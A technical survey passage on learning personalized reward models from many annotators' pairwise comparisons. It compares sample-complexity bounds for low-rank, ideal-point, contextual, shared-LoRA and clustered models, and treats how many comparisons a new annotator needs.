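With 1,000 annotators, 1,000 items and $r = 4$, the bound requires about 28 comparisons per annotator, times a constant. Lu and Negahban ran simulations with $r = 4$ and equal numbers of annotators and items, from 100 to 250 of each. When they rescaled the sample size as the theorem suggests, the error curves for the different sizes nearly coincided. They also point out that the required number of comparisons is of the same order as the number of ratings required in matrix completion, where people give items numerical scores. This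 is a little surprising, because $p$ ratings imply $p(p-1)/2$ comparisons.

The theorem requires the comparisons to be drawn independently, and the scaling in its proof corresponds to choosing the annotator and the pair uniformly at random. If some items hardly ever came up, there would be too little data to estimate their columns. The theorem also limits how large the largest entry can be relative to a typical one. Lu and Negahban give the example of a table that is zero except for a +1 and a −1 in a single row. Its rank is 1, but the other annotators' answers provide no information about those two entries, so finding them would require sampling nearly the whole table.

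The penalty has an advantage when the rank is only approximately right. Where a model with fixed rank would keep its bias, the corresponding term in Lu and Negahban's bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, because the estimate can take on more directions when the data support them. (They prove the bound for $N$ up to roughly the square of the table's dimensions, times a logarithm.)

A table without features is of little use for language models, where nearly every response is new. If each comparison involves two new responses, then $J = 2Mn$, and the term $rJ/(Mn)$ equals $2r$ however many answers people give. With features, the table becomes $\Theta^\top\Phi$, where the columns of the known $d \times J$ matrix $\Phi$ are the items' feature vectors, and one can put the nuclear norm on the $d \times M$ matrix $\Theta$. The noise matrix shrinks to $d \times M$, and the same argument suggests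 an average error of order $(r + rd/M)/n$, up to the logarithm. Items no longer have to recur, but their feature differences have to vary in every direction. The parameters also give a reward to items that nobody has judged.

### One ideal point per annotator

A reward that is linear in length can favor long texts or short ones, but it can't favor medium-length ones. The ideal-point model can. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, give each annotator a preferred point $u_m$ in feature space, and items are better the closer they lie to it. Everybody measures closeness in the same way, using a $d\times d$ matrix $W$ that says how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts towards the distance. Writing $x$ for the feature vector of an item, we can take the reward to be minus the squared distance:

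$$R_m(x) = -(x-u_m)^\top W (x-u_m) = -x^\top W x + 2u_m^\top W x - u_m^\top W u_m .$$

The last term is the same for all items, so it cancels in every comparison. With $v_m = 2Wu_m$, the reward gap between items $x_1$ and $x_0$ is

$$\langle v_m,\, x_1 - x_0\rangle - \big(x_1^\top W x_1 - x_0^\top W x_0\big).$$

This reward is linear in the unknowns $v_m$ and $W$, although the original expression multiplied $u_m$ by $W$. Its features are the entries of $x$ and all their squares and products. Each annotator has their own weights on the entries, and all annotators share the same weights on the squares and products.

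For example, let $x$ be length in hundreds of words and $W = 1$. The reward gap of a 400-word text over a 100-word text is $6u_m - 15$. An annotator whose ideal length is 200 words has a gap of −3 and prefers the short text, while one whose ideal is 500 words has a gap of +15.

The matrix $W$ is symmetric, so it has $D = d(d+1)/2$ independent entries. Adding the $d$ entries of each $v_m$ gives $D + dM$ unknowns, or $d + D/M$ per annotator. With $d = 100$, a single annotator has 5,150 unknowns. This falls to 201 per annotator when 50 people share the metric, and to 105 when 1,000 do. Once $M$ is of order $d$, the metric adds no more unknowns than the ideal points do.

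Canal and colleagues prove that these counts are exact in an idealized setting where people report the reward gap itself, without noise. This setting requires at least $D + dM$ measurements in total, including at least $d$ from each person, and at least $D + d + 1$ items. For almost any set of items, a suitable choice of pairs with $d + D/M$ measurements from each person achieves the minimum total and the minimum number of items. They conjecture that random pairs work about as well for many annotators, but prove this only for one annotator.

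Real answers are noisy, and Canal and colleagues prove prediction guarantees for this case too, with the same kind of saving. The form of the rate follows from the single-annotator bound. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting all the parameters together is a single logistic regression with $D + dM$ unknowns and $Mn$ answers, so the average squared error is of order $(d + D/M)/n$ in the data norm. The problem is convex, so standard methods can compute the estimate.

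Sharing a metric still leaves each annotator with $d$ personal parameters. With $d = 4{,}096$, $W$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so even with a thousand annotators the model averages about 12,500 unknowns per annotator, three times as many as a separate linear reward. The metric must have low rank to reduce this number. If $W$ has rank $r$, then $v_m = 2Wu_m$ lies in the $r$-dimensional column space of $W$, so $v_m = U\alpha_m$ for a common $U$. The model is then the shared low-rank model plus one quadratic term that is the same for all annotators. Canal and colleagues show that a low-rank metric reduces the number of comparisons needed.

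The common metric is also a strong assumption about annotators. They may want different lengths, but their rewards must all fall at the same rate as a text moves away from their ideal. Someone who doesn't care about length fits the model only if nobody else cares about it either.

### Tastes computed from known facts about a person

In the models so far, nothing is known about an annotator except their answers. A company may also know someone's age, education or country. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, collect such facts in a vector $x$ of $d_x$ numbers (the "context") and model the reward as

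$$R(x,s,a) = x^\top\Theta\,\phi(s,a), \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\Theta) = r .$$

A person's reward parameter is therefore $\Theta^\top x$. Two people with the same context $x$ have the same reward, and $x$ also determines the reward of a person who has never made a comparison.

The $d_x \times d$ matrix $\Theta$ has $(d_x+d)r - r^2$ free parameters, regardless of how many people take part. With $d_x = 20$, $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, that is about 33,000. The data to estimate them could come from 33,000 people who answer one question each, so the approach suits a product with many users who rarely give feedback. But the model pools people with identical contexts, so if they disagree, it has the same errors as pooling within each such group.

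Lee and colleagues estimate $\Theta$ in two stages. On the first part of the data, they fit a rank-$r$ matrix by gradient descent on its two factors, and take its leading directions on the context side and on the feature side. They then rotate $\Theta$ so that these directions come first. If the directions were exactly right, only the top-left $r\times r$ block of the rotated matrix would be nonzero. Small errors in the directions make the two neighboring blocks nonzero too. The entries of the remaining block involve products of two errors, so they should be much smaller, and Lee and colleagues drop this block. That leaves $(d_x+d)r - r^2$ coordinates, which they estimate from the second part of the data by ordinary logistic regression.

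They finally choose a policy by pessimism and bound its suboptimality, i.e. how far its value falls short of the best policy's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most of order

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{(d_x+d)\,r + \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ counts all comparisons from all people. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is large if the data say little about the features that the best policy produces. Without the rank restriction, $d_xd$ would replace $(d_x+d)r$.

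In simulations with $d_x = 20$ and 29 features, this method lost less than two methods without the rank restriction, one of which was also pessimistic. The advantage narrowed as the true rank rose from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, a collection of prompts with answers from eight language models, scored by ten reward models. They used the ten scores as features, but drew the contexts at random and constructed a low-rank $\Theta$ themselves. The experiment therefore tests the estimator on realistic answers, but doesn't test whether age or education predicts what people prefer.

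### Does the context bound match the multi-party bound?

If $x$ has a single 1 in position $m$ and zeros elsewhere, it only says which annotator or group is answering. Then $d_x = M$, the rows of $\Theta$ are the parameters $\theta_m$, and the model is exactly the shared low-rank one. Lee and colleagues say that their bound matches the one of Zhong and colleagues in this case. Leaving out logarithms and coverage coefficients, the squares of the two bounds are

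$$\text{Lee and colleagues: } \frac{(M+d)r}{Mn} = \frac1n\Big(r + \frac{dr}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{Zhong and colleagues: } \frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{dr^2}{M}\Big).$$

The first bound is smaller than the second by a factor of $r$ and equals the number of unknowns. That would be remarkable for features that need not be Gaussian, but $M$ also appears in quantities that Lee and colleagues treat as constants.

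One is the coverage coefficient. Each label occurs in only one comparison out of $M$, so the covariance matrix of the contexts is $I/M$, and annotator $m$'s share of the full covariance is $\Sigma_m/M$. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average feature vector under the best common policy. If we judge policies by their average value over all annotators, the coefficient before dropping any coordinates satisfies

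$$(C^*)^2 = \sum_{m=1}^M \frac{1}{M^2}\,\bar\phi^\top\Big(\frac{\Sigma_m}{M}\Big)^{-1}\bar\phi = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \bar\phi^\top\Sigma_m^{-1}\bar\phi .$$

The claim holds under this check because the factors of $M$ cancel. For the value to a single annotator, the coefficient is larger by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so the cancellation fails. Dropping coordinates doesn't remove this extra factor if $\bar\phi$ lies in the shared directions. The bound for one annotator is then of order $\sqrt{(M+d)r/n}$, which is no better than fitting that annotator's reward separately.

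The context covariance does more damage in the first stage. The formal version of Lee and colleagues' estimation bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of contexts and features combined, and this eigenvalue is proportional to $1/M$. The bound on the squared error of $\hat\Theta$ therefore gains a factor of $M^2$, and so does the bound on the block that they drop. In a balanced population with parameters of length 1, where the singular values of $\Theta$ are about $\sqrt{M/r}$, the dropped block is negligible compared with the main term only if

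$$n \gg M^2r^3,$$

up to constants and logarithms. For ten groups and $r = 2$, the right side is 800. For a thousand annotators and $r = 8$, it is about 500 million comparisons each. (The constant $\gamma$ causes trouble as well, because the paper caps reward gaps using the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, which grows like $\sqrt M$. This is easy to fix, since a comparison by annotator $m$ involves only row $m$.)

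The rate is thus credible for a few large groups with a great many comparisons each, but the proof doesn't support it for many annotators with few answers. This may well be a flaw in the proof rather than the method, since the first-stage noise bound also doesn't account for the noise being spread over $M$ rows.

### Shared scores that are nonlinear

Park and colleagues model annotator $m$'s reward as $\langle\alpha_m, \psi(\phi(s,a))\rangle$, where the function $\psi$ that computes the $r$ scores may be nonlinear. They fit $\psi$ and all the weights $\alpha_m$ together by maximum likelihood and choose a pessimistic policy for each annotator.

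Counting parameters isn't precise enough for a general class of functions, so the theorem uses a kind of covering number, $\mathcal N$. It is the smallest number of narrow bands that together contain every set of choice probabilities the model allows, with a width of $1/(Mn)$. Under the diversity, uniqueness and sampling conditions described earlier, every annotator's suboptimality satisfies

$$\text{suboptimality}^2 \;\lesssim\; C^2\Big(\frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn} + \frac{r + \log(M/\delta)}{n}\Big),$$

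where $C$ is that annotator's coverage coefficient. (The full statement has another small term from regularization.) The first part is the cost of learning $\psi$, and the second that of the personal weights.

For linear scores, Park and colleagues bound the logarithm of $\mathcal N$ by $dr + Mr$, times a logarithm. Inserting this in the first part gives

$$\frac{r\,(dr+Mr)}{Mn} = \frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{dr^2}{M}\Big).$$

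This bound matches that of Zhong and colleagues up to logarithms, although the two groups worked independently. The factor $r$ in front of $\log\mathcal N$ and the $r^2$ term also have the same origin in both bounds.

Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on suboptimality of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, so even with unlimited annotators their upper bound for linear scores may be too large by a factor of up to $\sqrt r$. They leave this gap open, but the sharper result of Cai and colleagues for Gaussian features suggests that the upper bound, rather than the lower bound, is loose.

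The theorem allows nonlinear scores, but how much they loosen the bound depends on the number of annotators. If $\psi$ has $P$ parameters, $\log\mathcal N$ is typically of order $P + Mr$, so $P$ replaces $dr$. A small network that maps 4,096 features through 256 hidden units to 8 scores has about 1.05 million parameters. With a thousand annotators, its per-annotator term, $rP/M$, is about 8,400, compared with 262 for linear scores. With a hundred thousand annotators, the network's term falls to 84. With only a thousand, the network's bound is worse than the one for separate linear rewards, so the network is worthwhile only if linear rewards fit people badly.

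### Low-rank changes to a neural network

Developers often fine-tune large models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds a trainable matrix of low rank to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, use this to personalize a reward model. Annotator $m$'s reward depends on a $d_1\times d_2$ weight matrix, which is the initial matrix plus a change $BA_m$. The $d_1\times r$ factor $B$ is common to everybody, and the $r\times d_2$ factor $A_m$ is personal. If we write the changes side by side,

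$$(BA_1, \dots, BA_M) = B\,(A_1,\dots,A_M),$$

the result is a $d_1\times Md_2$ matrix of rank at most $r$. The low-rank restriction therefore applies to the stacked parameters, and the reward may be a nonlinear function of them. With $d_2 = 1$ and a linear reward, this is the model $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$ again, apart from the starting point.

Liu and colleagues don't assume that the true changes have rank $r$. Let $\nu_1\ge\nu_2\ge\dots$ be the squared singular values of the stacked true changes divided by $M$, and let $\tau = \sum_{j>r}\nu_j$ be the part that rank $r$ misses. Their theorem bounds annotator $m$'s squared suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms, by

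$$\frac{r}{\nu_r\,n}\Big(d_2 + \frac{d_1}{M}\Big) + \frac{rd_2}{n} + \frac{\sqrt\tau}{\nu_r} + b_m ,$$

where $b_m$ is the squared size of the part of this annotator's own change that the best rank-$r$ approximation misses. In a balanced population $\nu_r$ is about $1/r$, so the first term becomes $r^2(d_2 + d_1/M)/n$. For $d_2 = 1$ and $d_1 = d$, this is $(r^2 + dr^2/M)/n$ once more.

(Two points in the paper can mislead. Liu and colleagues describe a large $\nu_r$ as low diversity, while in Zhong and colleagues' sense it means that the population covers all $r$ directions well. And they give a sample size proportional to $1/\epsilon$ for a suboptimality of $\epsilon$, but since their bound is a square root, it should be $1/\epsilon^2$.)

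Allowing an approximate rank loosens the bound considerably. If the missing part has a mean square of $\tau = 0.01$ and $\nu_r = 1/8$, the bias term is 0.8. The bound then allows a loss of about 0.9, the square root of that term, although the missing part's root-mean-square size is only 0.1.

Liu and colleagues assume that parameters are bounded, that the reward has bounded first and second derivatives with respect to them, and that average squared differences between reward gaps in a large enough sample are within 10% of their expected values. They say that this avoids the restrictions of earlier models. According to their first theorem, which relies only on the conditions on the reward function, the estimated $B$ approaches the best shared directions. Those conditions can't be sufficient, because a reward that doesn't depend on its parameters satisfies them, and its comparisons provide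 no information about $B$. The theorem also needs some lower limit on how strongly the reward varies with the parameters, which the design condition provides in the linear case.

Sharing $B$ also reduces the parameter count by a smaller factor than sharing does in the linear model. Separate LoRA fits have $r(d_1+d_2)$ parameters per annotator, and sharing reduces this to $r(d_2 + d_1/M)$. For a square weight matrix, this at most halves the count, because the personal factor $A_m$ stays the same size. In the linear model, sharing reduces each annotator's personal parameters from $d$ to $r$.

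Liu and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active annotators. On Llama-3 8B, the best version of the method predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the improvement is modest and, for GPT-J, may be due to chance. Five annotators are also too few to show how the error falls with $M$.

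The table compares the bounds on squared error or squared suboptimality. It leaves out constants, logarithms, coverage coefficients and the common factor $1/n$, and assumes a balanced population where that matters.

| Model | What annotators share | What is observed about an annotator | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm penalty (Lu and Negahban) | A few patterns of item scores | Identity and answers | $r + rJ/M$, on average | Random sampling of a fixed set of items, no isolated large entries |
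| Ideal points (Canal and colleagues) | The distance metric | Identity and answers | $d + D/M$, on average | Everyone measures distance in the same way |
| Contexts (Lee and colleagues) | The matrix from contexts to tastes | Context and answers | $(d_x+d)r/M$, for the average value | Context determines taste, and is well spread |
| Nonlinear scores (Park and colleagues) | The function $\psi$ | Identity and answers | $r^2 + dr^2/M$ if $\psi$ is linear, for everyone | Diverse weights, representative sample from each annotator |
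| Shared LoRA (Liu and colleagues) | The factor $B$ | Identity and answers | $r^2(d_2 + d_1/M)$ plus a bias, for everyone | Smooth reward that identifies its parameters, nearly low-rank changes |

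## How many comparisons a new annotator needs

Except for the one for contexts, the bounds in the table apply to people whose own comparisons helped fit the shared part. Most users of a deployed language model are not among them. But if the shared directions are already known, learning a new person's reward requires estimating only $r$ weights instead of $d$ parameters.

### Freezing the shared directions

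Park and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure. They first fit the shared directions and the existing annotators' weights to those annotators' $Mn$ comparisons. They then freeze the estimated directions $\hat U$, collect $n_0$ comparisons from the newcomer, and fit only the newcomer's weights $\alpha_0$. With linear scores, the second stage is the logistic regression on $r$ scores described earlier.

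Under the same conditions as for existing annotators, the newcomer's pessimistic policy satisfies

$$\text{suboptimality}^2 \;\lesssim\; C^2\Big(\frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn} + \frac{r+\log(1/\delta)}{n_0}\Big),$$

again leaving out a small regularization term. (Park and colleagues state the theorem for $n_0 = n$ and say that their results extend to unequal numbers. They omit the proof because it follows the one for existing annotators. There, the part with $Mn$ comes from errors in the shared scores and the other part from randomness in the annotator's own answers, so only the latter involves $n_0$.)

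The newcomer's own answers reduce the part that depends on $n_0$. The remaining error comes from the existing annotators' data, and the newcomer's answers cannot reduce it while $\hat U$ stays frozen.

The requirement of a representative sample, and hence of more than $d$ comparisons, also applies to the new annotator, but it is stricter than necessary. It covers every possible $\hat U$ at once because $\hat U$ depends on the existing annotators' answers. The new annotator's answers play no part in choosing $\hat U$, so their sample only has to be representative along the directions that $U$ and $\hat U$ span. There are at most $2r$ of these, so the number of comparisons needed is on the order of $r$.

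### When each error dominates

For linear scores, the inherited part of the theorem is $(r^2 + dr^2/M)/n$ up to logarithms, which is probably too large for the reasons given earlier. Counting unknowns gives a more realistic figure. Rescale the features so that $\Sigma_* = I$. The squared error of column $u_j$ is about $d/(\kappa nM\nu_j)$, and it affects the newcomer in proportion to their squared weight $\alpha_{0j}^2$ on that column. Adding up the columns gives

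$$\text{inherited squared error} \;\approx\; \frac{d}{\kappa Mn}\sum_{j=1}^r \frac{\alpha_{0j}^2}{\nu_j}.$$

If newcomers come from the same population as the existing annotators, $\alpha_{0j}^2$ is $\nu_j$ on average, so the sum is $r$ on average. The newcomer's total squared error is then about

$$\frac{r}{\kappa n_0} + \frac{dr}{\kappa Mn}.$$

For example, let 10,000 existing annotators have answered 100 questions each, with $d = 4{,}000$, $r = 10$ and $\kappa = 1/4$.

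| Newcomer's comparisons $n_0$ | Error from own answers | Inherited error | Total with $\hat U$ frozen | Fitting all $d$ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 | undetermined |
| 250 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | undetermined |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | undetermined |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

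The two errors are equal at $n_0 = Mn/d$, here 250 comparisons. Further comparisons improve the frozen fit little. Fitting all $d$ parameters becomes better than freezing at about $n_0 = Mn/r$, or 100,000 comparisons, so freezing is clearly better for an ordinary user. A fit that lets the newcomer's parameter leave the subspace at a penalty could use additional comparisons sooner. If a pooled reward has a squared error of 1, the frozen fit becomes more accurate than the pooled reward after about 48 comparisons, compared with 40 when $U$ is known exactly.

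The method needs enough data from other annotators. With 1,000 existing annotators instead of 10,000, the inherited error rises to 1.6. If reward gaps are typically around 1, predicting a gap of zero for every pair would do better.

A newcomer with a rare taste also inherits a larger error. In the earlier example, where 990 annotators share one taste and 10 share another, the inherited error is a hundred times larger for a newcomer with the minority's taste than for one with the majority's.

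### A taste outside the shared directions

So far the newcomer's true parameter was in the span of $U$. Now let $\theta_0 = U\alpha_0 + e$, where $e$ is perpendicular to the shared directions, and suppose that $U$ is known exactly. With $r = 2$, we can picture the shared directions as a plane and $\theta_0$ as a point above it. The frozen fit can only choose points in the plane, and the closest one is directly below $\theta_0$, at a distance of $\|e\|$. By Pythagoras,

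$$\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_0\|^2 = \|\hat\theta_0 - U\alpha_0\|^2 + \|e\|^2 .$$

More answers from the newcomer can reduce only the first term on the right. The inherited error arises because an error in $\hat U$ tilts the plane, so even a newcomer who fits the shared structure perfectly ends up slightly above or below it. More data from existing annotators reduces the tilt but not $e$.

Suppose the existing annotators care only about length and warmth, and the newcomer has $\theta_0 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, where the third feature is a safety warning. The squared error then cannot fall below 0.64. If two responses differ only in the warning, the frozen model gives them equal rewards, although the warning matters most to this person.

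The fit to the shared features may look good. If feature differences are Gaussian, the newcomer's taste for warnings acts like extra noise in their answers about length and warmth. The fitted weight on length converges to about 0.53 instead of 0.6, so the newcomer appears to have mild tastes or to answer carelessly. The predicted probabilities are still close to the observed frequencies at every level of the predicted gap.

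Asking the same question twice can distinguish between these explanations. On random pairs, the newcomer would give the same answer both times 59% of the time, while the frozen model predicts 53%. Detecting the difference takes about 300 repeated questions, and people who remember their first answer would distort the result.

Another test uses the residuals. If $\hat p_i$ is the frozen model's prediction for answer $y_i$, the average of $(y_i - \hat p_i)X_i$ should be close to zero when the model is right. If the annotator has an outside taste, the average is close to $\kappa e$. If we suspect in advance that the taste concerns warnings and test only that direction, about 25 comparisons produce a signal of two standard errors. If $e$ could point anywhere in a space of 4,000 features, we need roughly 1,100 comparisons. Estimating $e$ takes far more comparisons than detecting that the annotator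 doesn't fit the model, because the squared error of the estimate stays above 0.64 until about 25,000 comparisons.

It is more efficient to ask about pairs that have equal shared scores but differ in other features. Whatever the newcomer's weights are, the frozen model gives each item in such a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so a consistent preference is evidence that the newcomer cares about something outside the shared features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a related approach in robotics, directing people's attention to features that their earlier teaching left underspecified, but it needs a list of candidate features.

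The features may also be incomplete. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also about robots, describes any finite feature set as a truncation of the infinite set needed to express every reward. A residual test on $\phi$ can miss a taste that $\phi$ does not represent, but repeated questions can still reveal it because they don't rely on the features.

Requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one restricts newcomers further. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each person an ideal point that is a weighted average of $r$ prototypes learned from existing annotators. They acknowledge that the model doesn't generalize to newcomers whose ideal points lie outside the prototypes' convex hull, which is the set of all such averages. This excludes people with a stronger version of an existing taste, even when their ideal points lie in the prototypes'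 span.

### Why more answers from the same people are not enough

The formula for the inherited error assumes that the existing annotators already cover every direction a new annotator might care about. Under that assumption, $M$ and $n$ appear only as the product $Mn$, so the formula gives the same error for 100 annotators with 10,000 answers each as for 10,000 annotators with 100 each.

Suppose 1% of the population cares about a direction that matters to nobody else. A random sample of 100 annotators includes none of these people with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Then $\nu_r = 0$, and even a million answers from each annotator give no information about that direction. With 1,000 annotators, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

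Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, avoid assuming coverage by treating the annotators as a random sample from a population. They scale the prediction loss to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model, they bound the difference between its average loss on the data and its expected loss for a randomly drawn person. When $M$ is large, the bound is approximately

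$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{M}\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\Big)} .$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one annotator's comparisons, averaged over annotators, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of annotators' average losses. The proof replaces each annotator's $n$ losses with their mean, which leaves $M$ independent numbers, each with the variance in brackets. It then applies Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value.

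If $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$ and $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$, the average loss over 100 annotators with 100 comparisons each has a standard error of 0.0102. With unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people, it would still be 0.0100. Spreading the same total of 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 people lowers the standard error to 0.0037.

Barreto and colleagues bound the error in measuring the loss of a given model. For a fixed total number of comparisons, this bound is smallest when every annotator answers one question, which they say may not be feasible. One answer per person is also too few for learning the shared directions, which, as before, requires at least two. Their bound for a fitted model also depends on the size of the model class, which grows when every annotator has separate weights.

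Chen and colleagues prove one bound for existing annotators and another for newcomers, and the difference between them is instructive. Both bounds concern the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts than the best model of its kind. Up to constants and logarithms, they are

$$\text{existing annotators: } \sqrt{\frac{d^2 + dr}{Mn} + \frac rn}, \qquad\qquad \text{newcomers: } \sqrt{\frac{d^2 + dr^2}{M}} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{n_0}} .$$

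The bound for newcomers uses the same number of comparisons per person as the bound for existing annotators. The $d^2$ comes from the distance matrix that all annotators share. More answers per existing annotator reduce the error from this shared matrix in the bound for those annotators, but only more annotators reduce it in the bound for newcomers. The numbers are far from practical. With $d = 100$ and $r = 5$, the shared term for newcomers falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when the number of annotators $M$ exceeds 12,500, even without the constant of 18.

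When the population is unknown, the cautious assumption is that the bound depends on $M$ alone. If the annotators span all the shared directions, more answers from them also help newcomers, as the formula with $Mn$ suggests.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. Accuracy for 500 newcomers rose with the number of training annotators, and 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well to a newcomer. With ten comparisons, the method predicted about 70% of newcomers' choices. Adapting the last layer of a pooled reward model with the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving the model unadapted. In this experiment, it was therefore important to learn the shared scores from data that recorded who made each comparison.

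In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, some people preferred longer summaries and others shorter ones. With ten comparisons per newcomer, their model correctly predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices, compared with 92.8% for existing annotators. The model used two prototypes, so it had to estimate only one number for each newcomer. Results for real annotators are less consistent, and in some datasets adapting the model to a few of an annotator's answers did not help.

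### Choosing the newcomer's questions

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of comparisons by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. After every answer, they refit the new annotator's weights and compute the Fisher information, with a small penalty added. They then find the direction in the $r$-dimensional score space about which the answers so far are least informative, and generate two responses that differ in that direction.

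They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a newcomer's weights. Their abstract gives 10, and their study with 28 volunteers used 15. The volunteers then preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In a separate test, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

These figures are empirical. Shenfeld and colleagues justify their rule with a confidence region whose radius grows exponentially with $r$, although this doesn't affect which question the rule selects. Fifteen answers also don't determine the rewards precisely. With six weights and random questions whose answers are close to coin flips, $r/(\kappa n_0)$ is 1.6, so predicted reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of about 1.3. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*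 (2026) criticizes existing factorization methods for representing a user's weights as a single point without measuring this uncertainty.

The selection rule uses only the $r$ learned scores, so it isn't designed to test whether a new annotator has preferences those scores don't capture. Using some questions to compare items with equal scores would test for this, but it would slow down learning the annotator's weights.

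## Annotators who fall into groups

Personal weights require enough answers from each annotator to estimate $r$ numbers. If people instead fall into a few types, and everyone of the same type has the same reward, an annotator's answers only have to show which type they belong to. The clustered model has $K$ rewards with parameters $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, and each annotator holds exactly one of them:

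$$\theta_m = \beta_{c(m)}, \qquad c(m) \in \{1, \dots, K\}.$$

Both the rewards and the labels $c(m)$ are unknown.

The matrix $\Theta$ then has at most $K$ distinct columns, so its rank is at most $K$, and the clustered model is a special case of the shared low-rank one. But a low-rank population need not form clusters. If everybody cares only about length, with weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the rank is 1 but there are no groups. Cutting the range into $K$ equal intervals leaves a mean squared error of $1/(3K^2)$ in the weights. If the weights vary in $r$ dimensions, halving the typical distance between annotators and their cluster's center takes about $2^r$ times as many clusters, or roughly a thousand times as many for $r = 10$.

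When annotators really do fall into clusters, a clustered model needs less data than a low-rank one. If the cluster labels were known, the $M_k$ annotators in cluster $k$ could pool their answers and get a squared error of about $d/(\kappa n M_k)$, where $\kappa$ is again a typical value of $p(1-p)$. The average over all annotators is $Kd/(\kappa Mn)$. The error of the low-rank model with $r = K$ has the same term plus $K/(\kappa n)$ for the personal weights, which doesn't shrink as more annotators are recruited. The clustered model replaces this second term with one for the chance of a wrong cluster label, which falls exponentially with $n$.

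### How many answers identify a cluster

Suppose there are two clusters with known rewards, and let $h = \|\beta_1 - \beta_2\|_\Sigma$ be the root-mean-square difference between their reward gaps. The natural test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of an annotator's answers,

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \frac{P_{\beta_1}(y_i \mid X_i)}{P_{\beta_2}(y_i \mid X_i)},$$

and chooses the first cluster if $L$ is positive. For moderate gaps, $L$ has a mean of about $+n\kappa h^2/2$ for members of the first cluster and $-n\kappa h^2/2$ for members of the second, with variance $n\kappa h^2$ in both cases. With $Z$ a standard normal variable, this gives

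$$P(\text{wrong cluster}) \approx P\big(Z > \tfrac12 h\sqrt{\kappa n}\big), \qquad n \approx \frac{4z^2}{\kappa h^2},$$

where $z$ is the normal quantile for the error rate one accepts. With $\kappa = 1/4$:

| Difference in reward gaps, $h$ | Answers for a 5% error rate | For a 1% error rate | To place 1,000 annotators with no mistakes (95% probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 173 | 346 | 970 |
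| 1 | 43 | 87 | 240 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 61 |

(If one cluster has a gap of +1 on every pair and the other −1, the test is a majority count, and the exact error rate after 11 answers is 4.8%.)

Neither $d$ nor $r$ appears in the formula, but $h$ is an average over the questions asked, so the number needed depends on which questions are chosen. If the clusters' gaps differ by 2 on one question in a hundred and agree on the rest, $h$ is 0.2 and the test needs about 1,080 random questions. It would need only 11 if the gaps differed by 2 on every question asked.

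When clusters are hard to tell apart, confusing them does little harm, since a wrong cluster label causes a squared error of only $h^2$. Multiplying $h^2$ by the probability of a mistake and maximizing over $h$ gives an expected squared error of at most about $0.66/(\kappa n)$. This is less than the expected squared error from estimating a single personal weight, which is $1/(\kappa n)$.

### Finding the clusters

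In practice the cluster rewards have to come from the same answers as the labels. Park and colleagues first estimate the shared scores as in the low-rank model and freeze them. Their Algorithm 3 then chooses $K$ weight vectors to maximize

$$\sum_{m=1}^M \max_{k \le K} \sum_{i=1}^n \log P_{\beta_k}(y_{m,i} \mid X_{m,i}), \qquad \beta_k = \hat U\alpha_{(k)}$$

The formula is written here for linear scores. The inner maximum selects the reward that best explains each annotator's answers. Finally, the algorithm groups annotators by their selected reward and finds one policy per cluster. A company then has to maintain $K$ models instead of $M$, which is a large part of the appeal.

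Algorithm 3 does not specify how to do the maximization. The obvious way is to alternate between assigning each annotator to the best-fitting reward and refitting each reward to its annotators' answers. Like the alternating fit of $U$ and the weights, this may stop at a poor local optimum. Park and colleagues give a practical version that fits policies instead of rewards, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It initializes each of the $K$ policies from the answers of one randomly chosen annotator. In every round, it draws $K$ annotators at random, reassigns them, and takes a few training steps on their data.

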